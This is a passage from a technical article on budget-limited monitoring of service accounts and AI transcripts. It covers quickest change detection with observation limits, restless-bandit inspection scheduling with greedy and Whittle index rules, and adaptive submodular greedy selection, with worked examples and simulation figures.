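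A very strict false-alarm limit requires a very high alarm threshold, and most of the delay comes from collecting enough evidence to reach it. Once the account has turned, the belief that it has turned falls below the observation threshold only a few times before staying above it. Skipping therefore adds a bounded number of sessions to the delay, while the total delay keeps growing as the false-alarm limit gets stricter.

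Two delays can have a ratio close to one and still differ by a large amount. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three grades of asymptotic optimality. The first requires only that the ratio of the delays approach one, the second that their difference stay below some constant, and the third that the difference vanish.

The limit can also be far from any realistic setting. In one set of simulations, each account had a 5% chance of turning per session, and the monitor observed only 7.5% of sessions before the change. The delays below are in sessions, and those for full observation come from a formula.

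| False-alarm probability | Delay with two thresholds | Delay with full observation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0043 | 30 | 13 | 2.3 |
| 0.000079 | 42 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 0.0000014 | 54 | 37 | 1.5 |
| $9.7\times10^{-9}$ | 69 | 52 | 1.3 |
| $1.2\times10^{-22}$ | 165 | 149 | 1.1 |

The gap is about 17 sessions in every row, so the ratio improves only because the delay with full observation gets longer. Much of the gap comes from the first 26 sessions of every account, which the rule skips because it uses an observation threshold of 73% to meet such a tight cap. By the end of those sessions, about 74% of accounts have turned. A service that expects people to open accounts in order to abuse them could not accept leaving these sessions uninspected.

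The results are much better with a looser cap. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, for normally distributed readings and moderate false-alarm probabilities, the delay stays within 10% of the full-observation test's when the monitor cuts its observations by more than half. In the original simulations, where the mean rose by one standard deviation and the false-alarm probability was 0.0001, the monitor could cut observations by up to 25% with almost no extra delay and by up to 70% with 10% more delay. These savings all come from the period before the account turns, because the monitor observes almost every session afterwards.

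In simulations where both methods observed half the sessions before the change, the two-threshold rule also detected changes much sooner than random skipping. Random skipping observes each session with a fixed probability, whatever the monitor's belief. It still discards half the evidence after the account turns, when the monitor needs it, which replaces $D$ with $D/2$ in the delay formula. If accounts turn with probability 1% per session, the delay is then 93% longer in the limit of very rare false alarms. If they turn with probability 50%, it is only 17% longer, because the passage of time is already strong evidence of a change. Accounts on most services rarely turn, so an operator that spends its whole inspection budget on a random sample probably detects changes much later than it could.

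### When the operator does not know how often accounts turn

The two-threshold rule requires knowing $\lambda$, because it uses $\lambda$ to raise the belief during skipped sessions. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) removed this requirement by adapting an older method, CuSum (short for "cumulative sum").

CuSum keeps a running score. Each observation adds its log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the observation is more typical of an abusive account and negative if it is more typical of a benign one. The score never falls below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

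The data-efficient version, DE-CuSum, lets the score go below zero. While the score is negative, the monitor skips observations and adds a fixed amount $\mu$ per session. It starts observing again when the score returns to zero. With $\mu=0.1$ and the same readings as before, a first reading of −1 takes the score to −1.03, and the monitor skips 11 sessions. DE-CuSum observes new accounts from their first session, unlike the earlier rule.

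Without a probability of turning, the constraints also have to change. The false-alarm constraint becomes a minimum average time between false alarms, and the observation constraint becomes a cap on the long-run fraction of benign sessions that the monitor observes. This fraction is roughly $\mu/(\mu+D_0)$, where $D_0$ is the average amount by which an observation of a benign account lowers the score. For these readings $D_0$ is also 0.28, so $\mu=0.1$ should give 26%. A simulation with a high alarm threshold gave 24.8%. The formula is less accurate for larger $\mu$. At $\mu=0.6$ it gives 68%, but the simulated figure was 58%.

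Delay now means the worst-case delay over all the times the account might turn. Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that DE-CuSum's delay exceeds that of full CuSum by at most a constant, however strict the false-alarm limit. In simulations, DE-CuSum added little delay when it observed half the sessions and about six sessions of delay when it observed a quarter. Skipping half the sessions at random did considerably worse.

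Skipping also makes false alarms rarer, because the monitor can't raise an alarm while the score is negative. At high thresholds, a monitor that observes a quarter of sessions has about a quarter as many false alarms, so it can lower its alarm threshold by $\log 4$, or about 1.4. With these readings, that shortens the delay by about five sessions. The six-session penalty already includes this kind of adjustment.

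A stricter measure of delay also takes the worst case over all observations before the change. On that measure the delay is infinite unless the score has a floor, because one very reassuring reading just before the change could stop observations for any length of time. A floor of $-h$ limits each gap between observations to about $h/\mu+1$ sessions. This matters for stolen accounts, because a thief who takes over after an unusually clean session goes unobserved the longest.

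### Several detectors, each with its own cap

An operator may have several detectors, such as a small model, a large model and a team of people, each with a separate capacity. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) extends CuSum to this case. Its method caps the fraction of time the monitor uses each detector before the change, and can include the option of not observing.

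With two detectors, the monitor starts with the better one. When the score falls below zero, it switches to the cheaper one and continues to update the score. It switches back when the score returns to zero or after a set number of readings from the cheaper detector. This number can be fractional, which lets the monitor meet the cap exactly by randomising. For example, a setting of 2.3 means two readings with probability 0.7 and three with probability 0.3. With three detectors, the monitor applies the same procedure to the two cheaper ones whenever the score is negative. In a two-detector simulation with equal use of each, this method detected changes sooner than switching at random.

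Lubenia and Banerjee rank detectors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can order pairs that Blackwell dominance leaves unranked. The full review from the earlier comparison, with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, has a divergence of 1.76. The stricter detector, with rates of 60% and 1%, has a divergence of 2.09, so it ranks higher. The ranking reflects how fast evidence builds up over a long series of observations when false alarms must be very rare, and it doesn't determine which detector is better for a single decision.

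The worst-case delay again stays within a constant of what the best detector would achieve if used all the time, but the constant can be very large. In one of the simulated three-detector settings, the caps were 1% for the best detector and 19% for the middle one, with the cheapest running the rest of the time. The monitor could take up to 70 readings from the middle detector before returning to the best one, with up to 10 readings from the cheapest after each middle reading. The proven bound therefore adds $70+70\times10=770$ sessions to the method's ordinary delay. The typical delay is probably far shorter, but an operator whose staff can review only 1% of sessions would have to find it by simulation.

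## Which account should be checked next when any of them may turn harmful?

The last two sections mostly followed one account at a time. An operator with many accounts and only a few inspections per period must also choose which accounts to check, and any account can turn harmful while it goes unchecked. Researchers call this a restless bandit problem. It extends the ordinary bandit problem, in which a gambler picks which of several slot machines to play and the idle machines stay the same, by letting the idle machines change too.

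This difference greatly affects how hard it is to compute an optimal policy, as the review *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) describes. For an ordinary bandit with discounted rewards, one can compute an index for each machine separately, and playing the machine with the highest index is optimal. For restless bandits, finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, even when every change of state is predictable.

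Yet the greedy rule is exactly optimal for one family of restless bandits. The theorems are about a radio looking for a free channel among several, and no published study has tested them on accounts. A harmful account corresponds to a free channel because each is what the search is trying to find.

### What happens to the belief about an account nobody inspects

Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that a harmful account is still harmful in the next period, and $p_{01}$ the probability that a benign account turns harmful. If inspections are always right and do not affect the account, a belief $\omega$ that the account is harmful becomes

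$$\omega'=\begin{cases}p_{11}&\text{after an inspection that finds harm}\\p_{01}&\text{after an inspection that finds none}\\p_{01}+(p_{11}-p_{01})\,\omega&\text{without an inspection.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose harm in an account persists from one period to the next with probability $p_{11}=0.9$, and a harmless account turns harmful with probability $p_{01}=0.01$. In the long run, an account is harmful 9.1% of the time. The monitor can inspect one of three accounts per period, and the greedy rule picks the one most likely to be harmful now.

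| Period | Belief, A | Belief, B | Belief, C | Inspected | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | A | Benign |
| 2 | 1.0% | 18.8% | 5.5% | B | Harmful |
| 3 | 1.9% | 90.0% | 5.9% | B | Harmful |
| 4 | 2.7% | 90.0% | 6.2% | B | Benign |
| 5 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 6.5% | C | Benign |
| 6 | 4.0% | 1.9% | 1.0% | A | |

Without an inspection, the belief that an account is harmful moves 11% of the way towards 9.1% in each period. Old findings therefore become less informative, and an account that passed an inspection slowly becomes worth inspecting again.

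### The greedy rule as a queue

The monitor in the table could have made the same choices without updating its beliefs. In *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access*, Zhao, Krishnamachari and Liu (2007) showed that the greedy rule reduces to a queue when $p_{11}\ge p_{01}$. The monitor ranks the accounts once, by its initial belief that each is harmful. It inspects the first account for as long as it finds harm, then sends that account to the back and moves on to the next.

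This works because drift can't make an account seem more likely to be harmful than one just found harmful, or less likely than one just found benign. The accounts in between keep their order. An operator therefore needs to know only that harm tends to persist, not how often accounts turn harmful or recover.

When $p_{11}<p_{01}$, an account is less likely to be harmful right after a harmful period than after a benign one, as with an attacker who attacks once and then waits. The greedy rule then keeps inspecting an account while it is benign and switches to another after finding harm, and the order of the uninspected accounts reverses every period.

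Zhao and colleagues proved that the greedy rule is optimal for two channels and conjectured that it is optimal for more.

### When the queue is optimal

Ahmad, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access*, proved the conjecture for persistent states. In account terms, the greedy rule is optimal for any number of accounts under these conditions:

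- The accounts are independent of each other and share the same $p_{11}$ and $p_{01}$. One person running several accounts would break this condition.
- Harm is persistent, so $p_{11}\ge p_{01}$.
- The monitor inspects one account per period, without error, and learns nothing about the others.
- It gains one unit whenever the inspected account is harmful.
- Inspections do not change the account.

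The result holds for any starting beliefs, horizon and discount factor. It also extends to infinite horizons, including the long-run average under a mild extra condition.

The proof compares two neighbouring accounts in the queue. Their order matters only if exactly one of them is harmful, and the account with the higher belief is more likely to be that one. Inspecting the harmful account first produces a hit immediately. The only possible advantage of inspecting the benign account first is that it then moves to the back of the queue.

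Ahmad and colleagues bound that advantage by imagining two inspectors who walk round the same circle of accounts, one starting a place behind the other. Each stays at an account while it is harmful and moves on when it is benign. If they ever meet, they make the same inspections from then on, and by then the one behind has missed at most once more than the other. Starting from a worse place in the queue therefore loses at most one later hit, and the immediate hit makes up for that loss.

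If harm is not persistent, the greedy rule is still optimal for up to three accounts, or for any number when the discount factor is at most one half. With four accounts and a larger discount factor, it can be suboptimal. Ahmad and colleagues give an example with $p_{11}=0.1$, $p_{01}=0.9$, four periods left and beliefs of 97%, 97%, 98% and 99%. Starting with the 98% account gives 2.4030 expected hits, compared with 2.4019 under the greedy rule.

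Two of the theorem's conditions fit monitoring badly. An operator with a screening score for every session learns about accounts it doesn't inspect, and a new score can move an account up or down the queue. The theorem does not cover that case.

The other is the reward. A radio benefits from every period on a free channel, so staying there makes sense. With the numbers above and a very large number of accounts, the greedy rule would find harm in 10 of every 21 inspections (48%), compared with 9% for random inspection. But on average those 10 hits come from a single account, so the greedy rule finds a new harmful account only once in 21 inspections, while random inspection finds one about once in 11. The theorem suits an operator that blocks harmful sessions one at a time and leaves the account open, but not one that wants to know which accounts are harmful.

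### Several inspections per period

Ahmad and Liu (2009) proved in *Multi-channel Opportunistic Access* that the greedy rule remains optimal however many accounts a team of reviewers inspects per period, provided harm is persistent and every harmful account found counts. Under this rule, the team inspects the accounts at the front of the queue, keeps those it finds harmful at the front, and sends the rest to the back.

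*On the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-channel Opportunistic Access* (Wang and Chen, 2011) gives counterexamples with a different reward. In its model, a radio can send on only one channel, so it gains one unit if at least one of the channels it checks is free. The same reward applies to an operator whose staff can follow up only one case per period, however many the reviewers find.

In one of the counterexamples, the monitor makes three inspections in each of two periods, with $p_{11}=0.5$ and $p_{01}=0.3$. The beliefs are 99%, 50%, 40%, 39%, 25% and 25%. The greedy rule inspects the first three accounts, but replacing the third with the fourth is slightly better. The 99% account almost guarantees a hit, so the swap loses very little in the first period, and it leaves a better candidate for the second. Wang and Chen report a gain of 0.000056, but their parameters give 0.000013, out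 of a total of about 1.83.

Liu, Liu and Ahmad (2013), in *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access*, connect the two results. Their monitor inspects $k$ accounts and can act on at most $m$ of those it finds harmful. With persistent harm and a finite horizon, the greedy rule is optimal if the discount factor is no larger than the ratio of the smallest to the largest possible value of finding one more harmful account. When the monitor can act on every harmful account it finds, each is worth one unit, so the ratio is 1 and the condition always holds.

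When it can act on only one, an extra hit is worth something only if all the other inspections miss. The condition becomes

$$\beta\le\left(\frac{1-p_{11}}{1-p_{01}}\right)^{k-1}.$$

For two inspections with $p_{11}=0.9$ and $p_{01}=0.01$, the limit on the discount factor $\beta$ is 0.10, so the guarantee doesn't help an operator who puts much weight on future results. The greedy rule may still do well above this limit. In Liu and colleagues' counterexample, with a discount factor of 0.8, it collects 3.3279 and a better plan collects 3.3283. They report that they found such failures only in extreme cases, with beliefs close to one or with a high $p_{11}$ and a low $p_{01}$.

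### Inspections that miss harm

Real inspections make mistakes. *Structure and Optimality of the Myopic Policy in Opportunistic Access* (2008) proves that the greedy rule is optimal for two channels when observations are noisy, and conjectures the same for more. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *On Optimality of Myopic Sensing Policy with Imperfect Sensing*, proved it for any number of identical channels and any discount factor, with a reward for every hit, if the error rate $\epsilon$ satisfies

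$$\epsilon<\frac{p_{01}(1-p_{11})}{p_{11}(1-p_{01})}.$$

For accounts, $\epsilon$ is the share of harmful accounts that an inspection misses. The paper swaps the definitions of its two error rates, but its formulas require this reading. False accusations do not appear in the condition because the radio always detects when it has sent on a busy channel. The equivalent for accounts is a follow-up that exposes every false accusation.

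With $p_{11}=0.9$ and $p_{01}=0.01$, the limit is 0.11%, or about one missed harmful account in 900. The full review in the earlier examples misses one in ten. The limit is so strict because the proof relies on the queue, which works only if every cleared account becomes the least suspicious. If an account believed 90% likely to be harmful passes the full review, that belief falls only to 47%, and to 43% by the next period. The greedy rule would probably inspect the account again at once, but this theorem doesn't establish whether that is optimal.

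### Accounts that differ

Accounts also differ in how often they turn harmful and how long they stay harmful, so a greedy rule can favour the wrong one. In one example, two accounts have $p_{01}=0.01$, inspections are perfect and two periods remain. Account A has a 30% chance of being harmful and, if it is, a 50% chance of remaining so. For Account B, these chances are 29% and 95%.

The greedy rule starts with A and averages 0.648 hits in total. Starting with B averages 0.677, because a hit on B almost guarantees another in the next period. The greedy rule's loss of 4% is small, but far larger than the losses in the published counterexamples with identical accounts.

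*On Optimality of Myopic Policy for Restless Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2012) gives a condition that allows for both differences between accounts and errors in inspection. With a reward for every hit, the greedy rule is optimal for any error rate and discount factor if $p_{11}-p_{01}$ is at most 0.5 for every account. This difference is the fraction of a finding's effect on the belief that remains after one period. The condition therefore requires at least half of the effect to disappear each period, which leaves little to gain from planning ahead.

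Accounts with persistent harm fail the condition. In the three-account example, the difference is 0.89, so the guarantee holds only for discount factors up to 0.56. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so when an operator's accounts fail it, the result may still hold, but it isn't guaranteed.

### When the operator bans the accounts it catches

Banning an account breaks the condition that inspections leave accounts unchanged. It also changes what the monitor should do next, because there is no reason to inspect an account that no longer exists.

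Suppose a new, benign account replaces each banned one. If inspections are perfect, the inspected place holds a benign account afterward, whether or not the monitor found harm. The monitor's belief about each place then depends only on the time since its last inspection, so past findings don't help with later choices.

When any account may turn harmful, the greedy rule is still optimal in the long run if the accounts are identical. It always picks the account that has gone longest without an inspection, so it checks the accounts in a fixed rotation with equal gaps. Equal gaps are best because the harm that builds up between inspections grows faster than the gap does, so doubling one gap adds more harm than halving another removes.

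The rule does much worse when accounts differ. Suppose an operator has 200 accounts and can inspect 20 per period. Each account in one half has a 0.9% chance of turning abusive per period, and each account in the other half has a 0.1% chance. An abusive account stays abusive until the operator bans it. The operator wants to minimise the average number of abusive accounts operating per period.

A fixed rota that ignores risk inspects every account once in 10 periods and leaves about 4.4 abusive accounts operating. The greedy rule inspects the riskier accounts every 5 or 6 periods and the others every 46, and leaves about 4.3, so it gains almost nothing from using all the information about risk. This is because it ranks two accounts with the same belief as equally urgent, even when one is low-risk. Banning the low-risk account prevents more harm, because its next inspection is much further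 off and the abuse would otherwise have continued for much longer.

### The Whittle index

In the late 1980s, Peter Whittle proposed a rule for restless bandits that includes these future effects. It replaces the limit on inspections in each period with a penalty for each inspection, the Lagrange multiplier of the previous section, so the operator can analyse each account separately.

The Whittle index of an account is the penalty per inspection at which inspecting the account now and letting it pass are equally good. It measures the value of inspecting the account now, including later effects. Each period, the monitor inspects the accounts with the highest indices, up to its inspection limit.

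The index is easy to derive for the accounts in the last example. Let $\lambda$ be the probability of turning abusive and $g(i)=1-(1-\lambda)^i$ the belief $i$ periods after an inspection. At a price $m$, inspecting the account every $j$ periods has an average cost of

$$\frac{m+g(1)+\dots+g(j-1)}{j}.$$

The index after $j$ periods is the price at which gaps of $j$ and $j+1$ cost the same:

$$m(j)=j\,g(j)-\big(g(1)+\dots+g(j-1)\big).$$

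When $\lambda$ is small, the belief is about $\lambda j$ and the index is about $\lambda j(j+1)/2$, so the index gives much more weight to the time since the last inspection than the belief does. A high-risk account after 6 periods and a low-risk account after 19 are about equally urgent by the index, at 0.183 and 0.188, although the beliefs are 5.3% and 1.9%.

| Rule | Gap, riskier accounts | Gap, other accounts | Abusive accounts operating |
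|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rota | 10 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Greedy | 5 or 6 | 46 | 4.3 |
| Whittle index | 6 or 7 | 19 | 3.5 |

No rule can do noticeably better than the index here, because 3.5 is also the minimum when the limit of 20 inspections applies only on average.

The index makes sense only if the account is indexable. This means that as the price rises, the set of beliefs at which it is best not to inspect the account only grows, from no beliefs to all of them. Otherwise, an account might be worth inspecting at prices of 2 and 4 but not at 3, and no single number could express its priority. The accounts in the example are indexable because $m(j)$ rises with $j$.

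When accounts are identical and the index rises with the belief, the Whittle rule and the greedy rule make the same choices. Computing the index is therefore worthwhile only if accounts differ in ways the belief does not capture. Algorithms in Niño-Mora's review test indexability and compute the index in a number of steps proportional to $n^3$ for an account with $n$ possible states.

### How close the index rule comes to the optimum

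The Whittle rule is generally not optimal. Whittle conjectured that it is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average gain per account approaches the best possible as the numbers of accounts and inspections grow in a fixed ratio, with the same mix of account types. According to Niño-Mora's review, Weber and Weiss showed that this is false in general but true if, in a very large population under the rule, the shares of accounts in each state settle at the same values from any starting point. If the shares can keep cycling, the rule may fall short of the best possible gain however many accounts there are.

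The condition is hard to check, although it always holds for accounts with three states. Verloop later proved similar results for populations that accounts join and leave, which better matches a real service with sign-ups and bans. More recent rules based on linear programming do not need indexability. Zhang and Frazier found that, under a condition that rules out certain ties, the total loss of one class of these rules stays below a constant as the population grows, so the loss per account approaches zero.

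Even indexability is hard to prove when inspections are imperfect. *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (Niño-Mora, 2026) studies projects in which a success proves that the state is good but a failure can occur in either state. For accounts, this means a reviewer never accuses a benign user but sometimes misses abuse. Earlier proofs of indexability needed restrictive assumptions, such as a discount factor of at most one half or the same nearly perfect detection that the greedy theorem assumes.

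The 2026 paper proves that the conditions for indexability hold in part of the model. Numerical tests over wide parameter ranges found no violation in the rest. The resulting index rule usually beat the standard alternatives, often by a large margin.

However, the index rule sometimes performed well below the upper bound on any policy's performance, and tests with two types of project gave no sign that it approaches the optimum as the population grows. An operator with varied accounts and fallible reviewers therefore can't assume that the rule is nearly optimal just because the user base is large. As with the earlier greedy rules, the gap between the rule's simulated performance and the upper bound limits how far the rule can fall short of the best policy.

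## When does greedy selection come within a constant factor of the best?

The accounts in the last section could turn harmful while the monitor was inspecting others, but an operator searching last month's traffic has a fixed pool of stored transcripts that do not change. The value of each inspection depends on what earlier ones have found. A tenth copy of the same phishing template adds little, while a new kind of attack may add a lot.

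For goals of this kind, greedy selection is often guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible gain. The theory comes from problems such as placing sensors and marketing products, and no published study has tested it on AI traffic.

### Diminishing returns

Let $f(A)$ be the total gain from inspecting a set $A$ of items. The function $f$ is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. For every $A\subseteq B$ and every item $e$ outside $B$,

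$$f(A\cup\{e\})-f(A)\;\ge\;f(B\cup\{e\})-f(B).$$

It is monotone if an extra item never lowers the total.

Suppose an operator has grouped similar transcripts into clusters and can inspect two clusters. It wants to find as many of six harm patterns as possible.

| Cluster | Patterns it reveals | Gain if inspected first | Gain after cluster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 1 |
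| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | |

Inspecting A and B reveals all six patterns. The greedy rule inspects C first because C has the largest immediate gain. Either remaining cluster then adds only one pattern, so the rule finds five of the six, or 83% of the optimum.

Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that greedy selection of $k$ items achieves at least $1-(1-1/k)^k$ of the best possible gain when $f$ is monotone and submodular and is zero for the empty set. This guarantee is 75% for two items and 65% for ten, and it approaches $1-1/e$, or 63.2%, as $k$ grows. The bound for two items cannot be improved, because greedy selection sometimes achieves exactly 75%. For example, if three clusters reveal patterns {1,2}, {3,4} and {2,3}, a greedy rule that breaks the initial tie in favour of {2,3} finds only three of the four patterns after two picks, while choosing {1,2} and {3,4} finds all four.

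### Letting each result guide the next choice

The operator in this example knows in advance what each cluster will reveal. In practice, an operator learns this only by inspecting items, and can use each result to choose the next one. Golovin and Krause (2010) extended the theorem to this case in *Adaptive Submodularity*.

Let $\psi$ be the results so far, and let $\Delta(e\mid\psi)$ be the expected gain from inspecting item $e$ next, given those results. The greedy policy picks the item with the largest $\Delta(e\mid\psi)$. It achieves at least $1-1/e$ of the expected gain of the best policy with the same number of inspections, under these conditions:

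- The operator knows the joint probabilities of the results, and inspecting an item does not change what the others contain.
- The gain is adaptive monotone, meaning that $\Delta(e\mid\psi)$ is never negative.
- The gain is adaptive submodular, meaning that $\Delta(e\mid\psi)$ never rises as more results arrive.
- Every inspection uses the same share of the budget.

Suppose each cluster in the example has a 50% chance of being unreadable, independently of the others. The greedy policy still starts with C, for an expected gain of 2. It then inspects A, which adds 0.5 on average if C was readable and 1.5 if it was not. A therefore adds 1 on average, for an expected total of 3.

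The best policy starts with A, then continues with B if A is readable and with C otherwise. Its expected gain is 3.25, so the greedy policy achieves 92% of the optimum. No fixed pair of clusters does better than 3.0, so the extra 0.25 comes from choosing the second cluster based on the first result.

### Why the greedy policy achieves at least 63%

Let $V^*$ be the best policy's expected gain from $k$ inspections and $G_i$ the greedy policy's expected gain after $i$ inspections. Golovin and Krause's proof has four steps:

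1. After $i$ greedy inspections, imagine running the whole of the best policy from the beginning, ignoring the results so far. Extra inspections never reduce the expected gain, so the combined total is at least $V^*$. The best policy's inspections therefore add at least $V^*-G_i$ on average.
2. There are at most $k$ of these inspections. Because of diminishing returns, none has a larger expected gain when the policy reaches it than it would have now. At least one item available now must therefore have an expected gain of at least $1/k$ of what the best policy would add.
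3. The greedy policy picks the item with the largest expected gain, so $G_{i+1}-G_i\ge(V^*-G_i)/k$.
4. Each inspection thus closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. After $k$ inspections the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^kV^*$, which is less than $V^*/e$.

In the original six-pattern example, the first pick must close at least half of a gap of six, and it closes four. The second must close at least half of the remaining two, and it closes one, the minimum.

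The same argument shows that the greedy policy, given twice as many inspections, gets at least 86% of what the best policy gets with the original number. An operator unsure of its planning can therefore compensate by adding reviewers.

A weaker guarantee still holds when the estimated gains contain errors. If each pick has at least $1/\alpha$ of the largest available gain, the guaranteed fraction is $1-e^{-1/\alpha}$. Estimates that are always between 80% and 120% of the true gain give $\alpha=1.5$ and a guarantee of 49%.

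Golovin and Krause cite Feige's proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the $1-1/e$ guarantee by any fixed amount, even for simple coverage problems, unless P = NP.

### Bounding the optimum for a particular pool

The 63% figure is for the worst possible pool. An operator can often prove a better figure for its own pool, because the best set of $k$ items gains at most

$$f(A)+\text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest remaining gains},$$

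whatever set $A$ the operator has already inspected. After cluster C in the first example, four patterns are known and the remaining gains are 1 and 1, so no pair of clusters can reveal more than six. The greedy result of five is therefore at least 83% of the optimum, and the operator can prove this without finding the best pair.

When results are random, each such bound holds only on average. An operator that computes a bound after every inspection cannot just keep the smallest, because it may be low by chance. Golovin and Krause averaged the bounds in their tests on temperature and traffic sensors, and these bounds were tighter than the worst-case guarantee.

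Diminishing returns also reduce the computation. An item's expected gain can only fall as the program picks more items, so an old estimate remains an upper limit. The program recalculates the gain of the item with the highest old estimate and picks it if the new gain still exceeds every other item's old estimate. In the sensor tests, this cut the number of gain calculations by a factor of about 3.5 to 7 for 46 temperature sensors and 30 to 38 for 357 traffic sensors.

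### Monitoring goals that satisfy the conditions

Finding known patterns satisfies the conditions if the results of different inspections are independent. Each item can reveal any number of patterns, with any probabilities, and the operator can give serious patterns more weight. The theorem requires a probability for each pattern in each item, so it does not cover patterns nobody has thought of.

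Capping the gain, for example by counting no more than five patterns, preserves adaptive submodularity when results are independent. Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019) show in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* that a cap does not preserve it in general, contrary to what Golovin and Krause state.

The operator may care more about how long patterns stay undiscovered. If each undiscovered pattern adds one unit of loss per inspection period, the greedy policy's total loss is at most four times the lowest possible, under the same diminishing-returns conditions. The greedy order in the first example is optimal by this measure. It leaves 6, 2 and 1 patterns undiscovered in successive periods, while starting with A and B leaves 6 and 3, for a total loss of 9 in both orders.

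The goal of ruling out explanations also qualifies. Suppose investigators have several possible explanations for an incident, and each one fully determines what every inspection would show. The gain is the total prior probability of the explanations eliminated. If the remaining explanations that predict "yes" have total probability $a$ and those that predict "no" have $b$, an inspection eliminates $2ab/(a+b)$ on average, so the greedy policy chooses the most even split available. With eight equally likely explanations, an inspection that splits them evenly eliminates 0.5 on average, and one that separates a single explanation from the rest eliminates 0.22.

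The 63% guarantee means little here, because the investigators want to know which explanation is true, and a single even split already eliminates half the probability. Golovin and Krause also bound the expected number of inspections needed to find the true explanation. With $H$ equally likely explanations, the greedy policy needs on average at most $(\ln(H-1)+1)^2$ times as many inspections as the best policy.

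If three inspections could separate eight explanations, this bound allows 26. Seven are always enough, because each useful inspection eliminates at least one explanation. The bound becomes informative only for large sets of explanations. With a thousand explanations and a best policy that needs ten inspections, it allows about 625. Esfandiari and colleagues later proved a bound that grows with the logarithm rather than its square, although it also depends on the number of available inspections.

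These results assume that inspections make no errors. If errors are independent across repeated inspections, the investigators can repeat an inspection, and Golovin and Krause cite guarantees by Nowak for greedy splitting in that case. But a model that misreads a transcript may well misread it the same way again. For such persistent errors, the known guarantees cover greedy policies that maximise a different gain, chosen because it has diminishing returns.

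### When inspections have different costs

A long agent session takes more time to review than a short chat, so the natural greedy rule picks the item with the largest gain per unit of review time among those that still fit in the budget. On its own, this rule can fail badly. Suppose the time budget is 1, one item takes 0.01 and has gain 0.02, and another takes 1 and has gain 1. The small item has twice the gain per unit of time, so the rule takes it first. The large item no longer fits, and the rule ends with 2% of the best gain. Shrinking the small item's review time and gain in proportion brings this fraction arbitrarily close to zero.

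Several repairs restore a guarantee when the gain of every set is known in advance:

| Method | Guaranteed share of the best gain |
|---|---|
| Gain per unit of cost alone | None |
| Stop at the first item that does not fit, then take the better of the greedy set and the best single item | 35.8% |
| Skip items that do not fit and continue, then make the same comparison | 42.9% |
| Try adding the best extra item at every stage of the greedy run, and keep the best result | 50% |
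| Try every starting set of at most two items, and complete each greedily | 63.2% |

*Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β⋆ ≈ 0.42944* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) settled the third figure, which earlier work had placed between 0.427 and 0.42945. In its worst case, the best set includes two large items that each take up about 46% of the budget. Many small items overlap slightly with the large ones, and the greedy rule keeps choosing them until neither large item fits. The second and third rows differ by one instruction, which is to skip an item that does not fit instead of stopping.

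The 50% method comes from *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max* (2019). It needs no extra gain calculations if the program already computes every item's gain at each step. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai, 2021) proved that starting sets of two items are enough for the guarantee in the last row, where an earlier method used three. With two-item starting sets, the number of calculations grows with the fourth power of the pool size, so a pool of 1,000 transcripts could require about a trillion.

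Most operators will not need that method, because a single transcript rarely uses much of the budget. Baliga and colleagues note that when no item costs more than a fraction $\delta$ of the budget, choosing by gain per unit of cost alone guarantees a fraction $1-e^{-(1-\delta)}$ of the optimum. That is 59% if the largest item costs a tenth of the budget and 62.8% if it costs a hundredth. An operator can also bound the optimum for its own pool, as it can when costs are equal. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) derives such a bound and reports that it typically proves a much higher fraction than the 40.5% the paper guarantees in the worst case.

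If results arrive one at a time, Golovin and Krause's theorem guarantees the full 63% for unequal costs, but only when the budget holds on average. Their policy picks the last item with a probability equal to the share of its cost that the remaining budget covers. In the two-item example, it always takes the small item, then takes the large one with probability 0.99. The expected cost is 1, but the policy usually spends 1.01.

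Under a hard cap, the operator can apply the theorem to a slightly smaller budget. If no inspection uses more than a fraction $\delta$ of the full budget, the monitor can start new inspections until it has used a fraction $1-\delta$ of that budget, then finish the last one it started. It therefore never exceeds the cap, and its guarantee is again $1-e^{-(1-\delta)}$.

The known guarantees are much weaker if items can be large and extra inspections can reduce the total gain. *Fast Adaptive Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization Subject to a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) analyses a policy that takes the best single item with probability one third and otherwise follows a randomised gain-per-cost rule. This policy is guaranteed one ninth of the optimum. *Beyond Pointwise Submodularity* (2021) guarantees a constant fraction of the optimum without assuming that returns also diminish for every fixed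 combination of results.

### Ordering inspections in batches

A review team usually receives a list of transcripts each morning. Larger batches save time but leave the team fewer chances to react to results. How much those lost chances matter depends on whether the results are related.

If the inspection results are independent, even a single batch chosen in advance comes within a constant factor of the best policy. Golovin and Krause cite a result by Asadpour and colleagues that the best fixed set then gains at least $1-1/e$ as much as the best policy that reacts to each result. Greedy selection gains at least the same fraction of what the best fixed set gains, so a greedy list drawn up in advance achieves at least about 40% of the optimum. In the example with unreadable clusters, the best fixed pair achieved 92% of the optimum.

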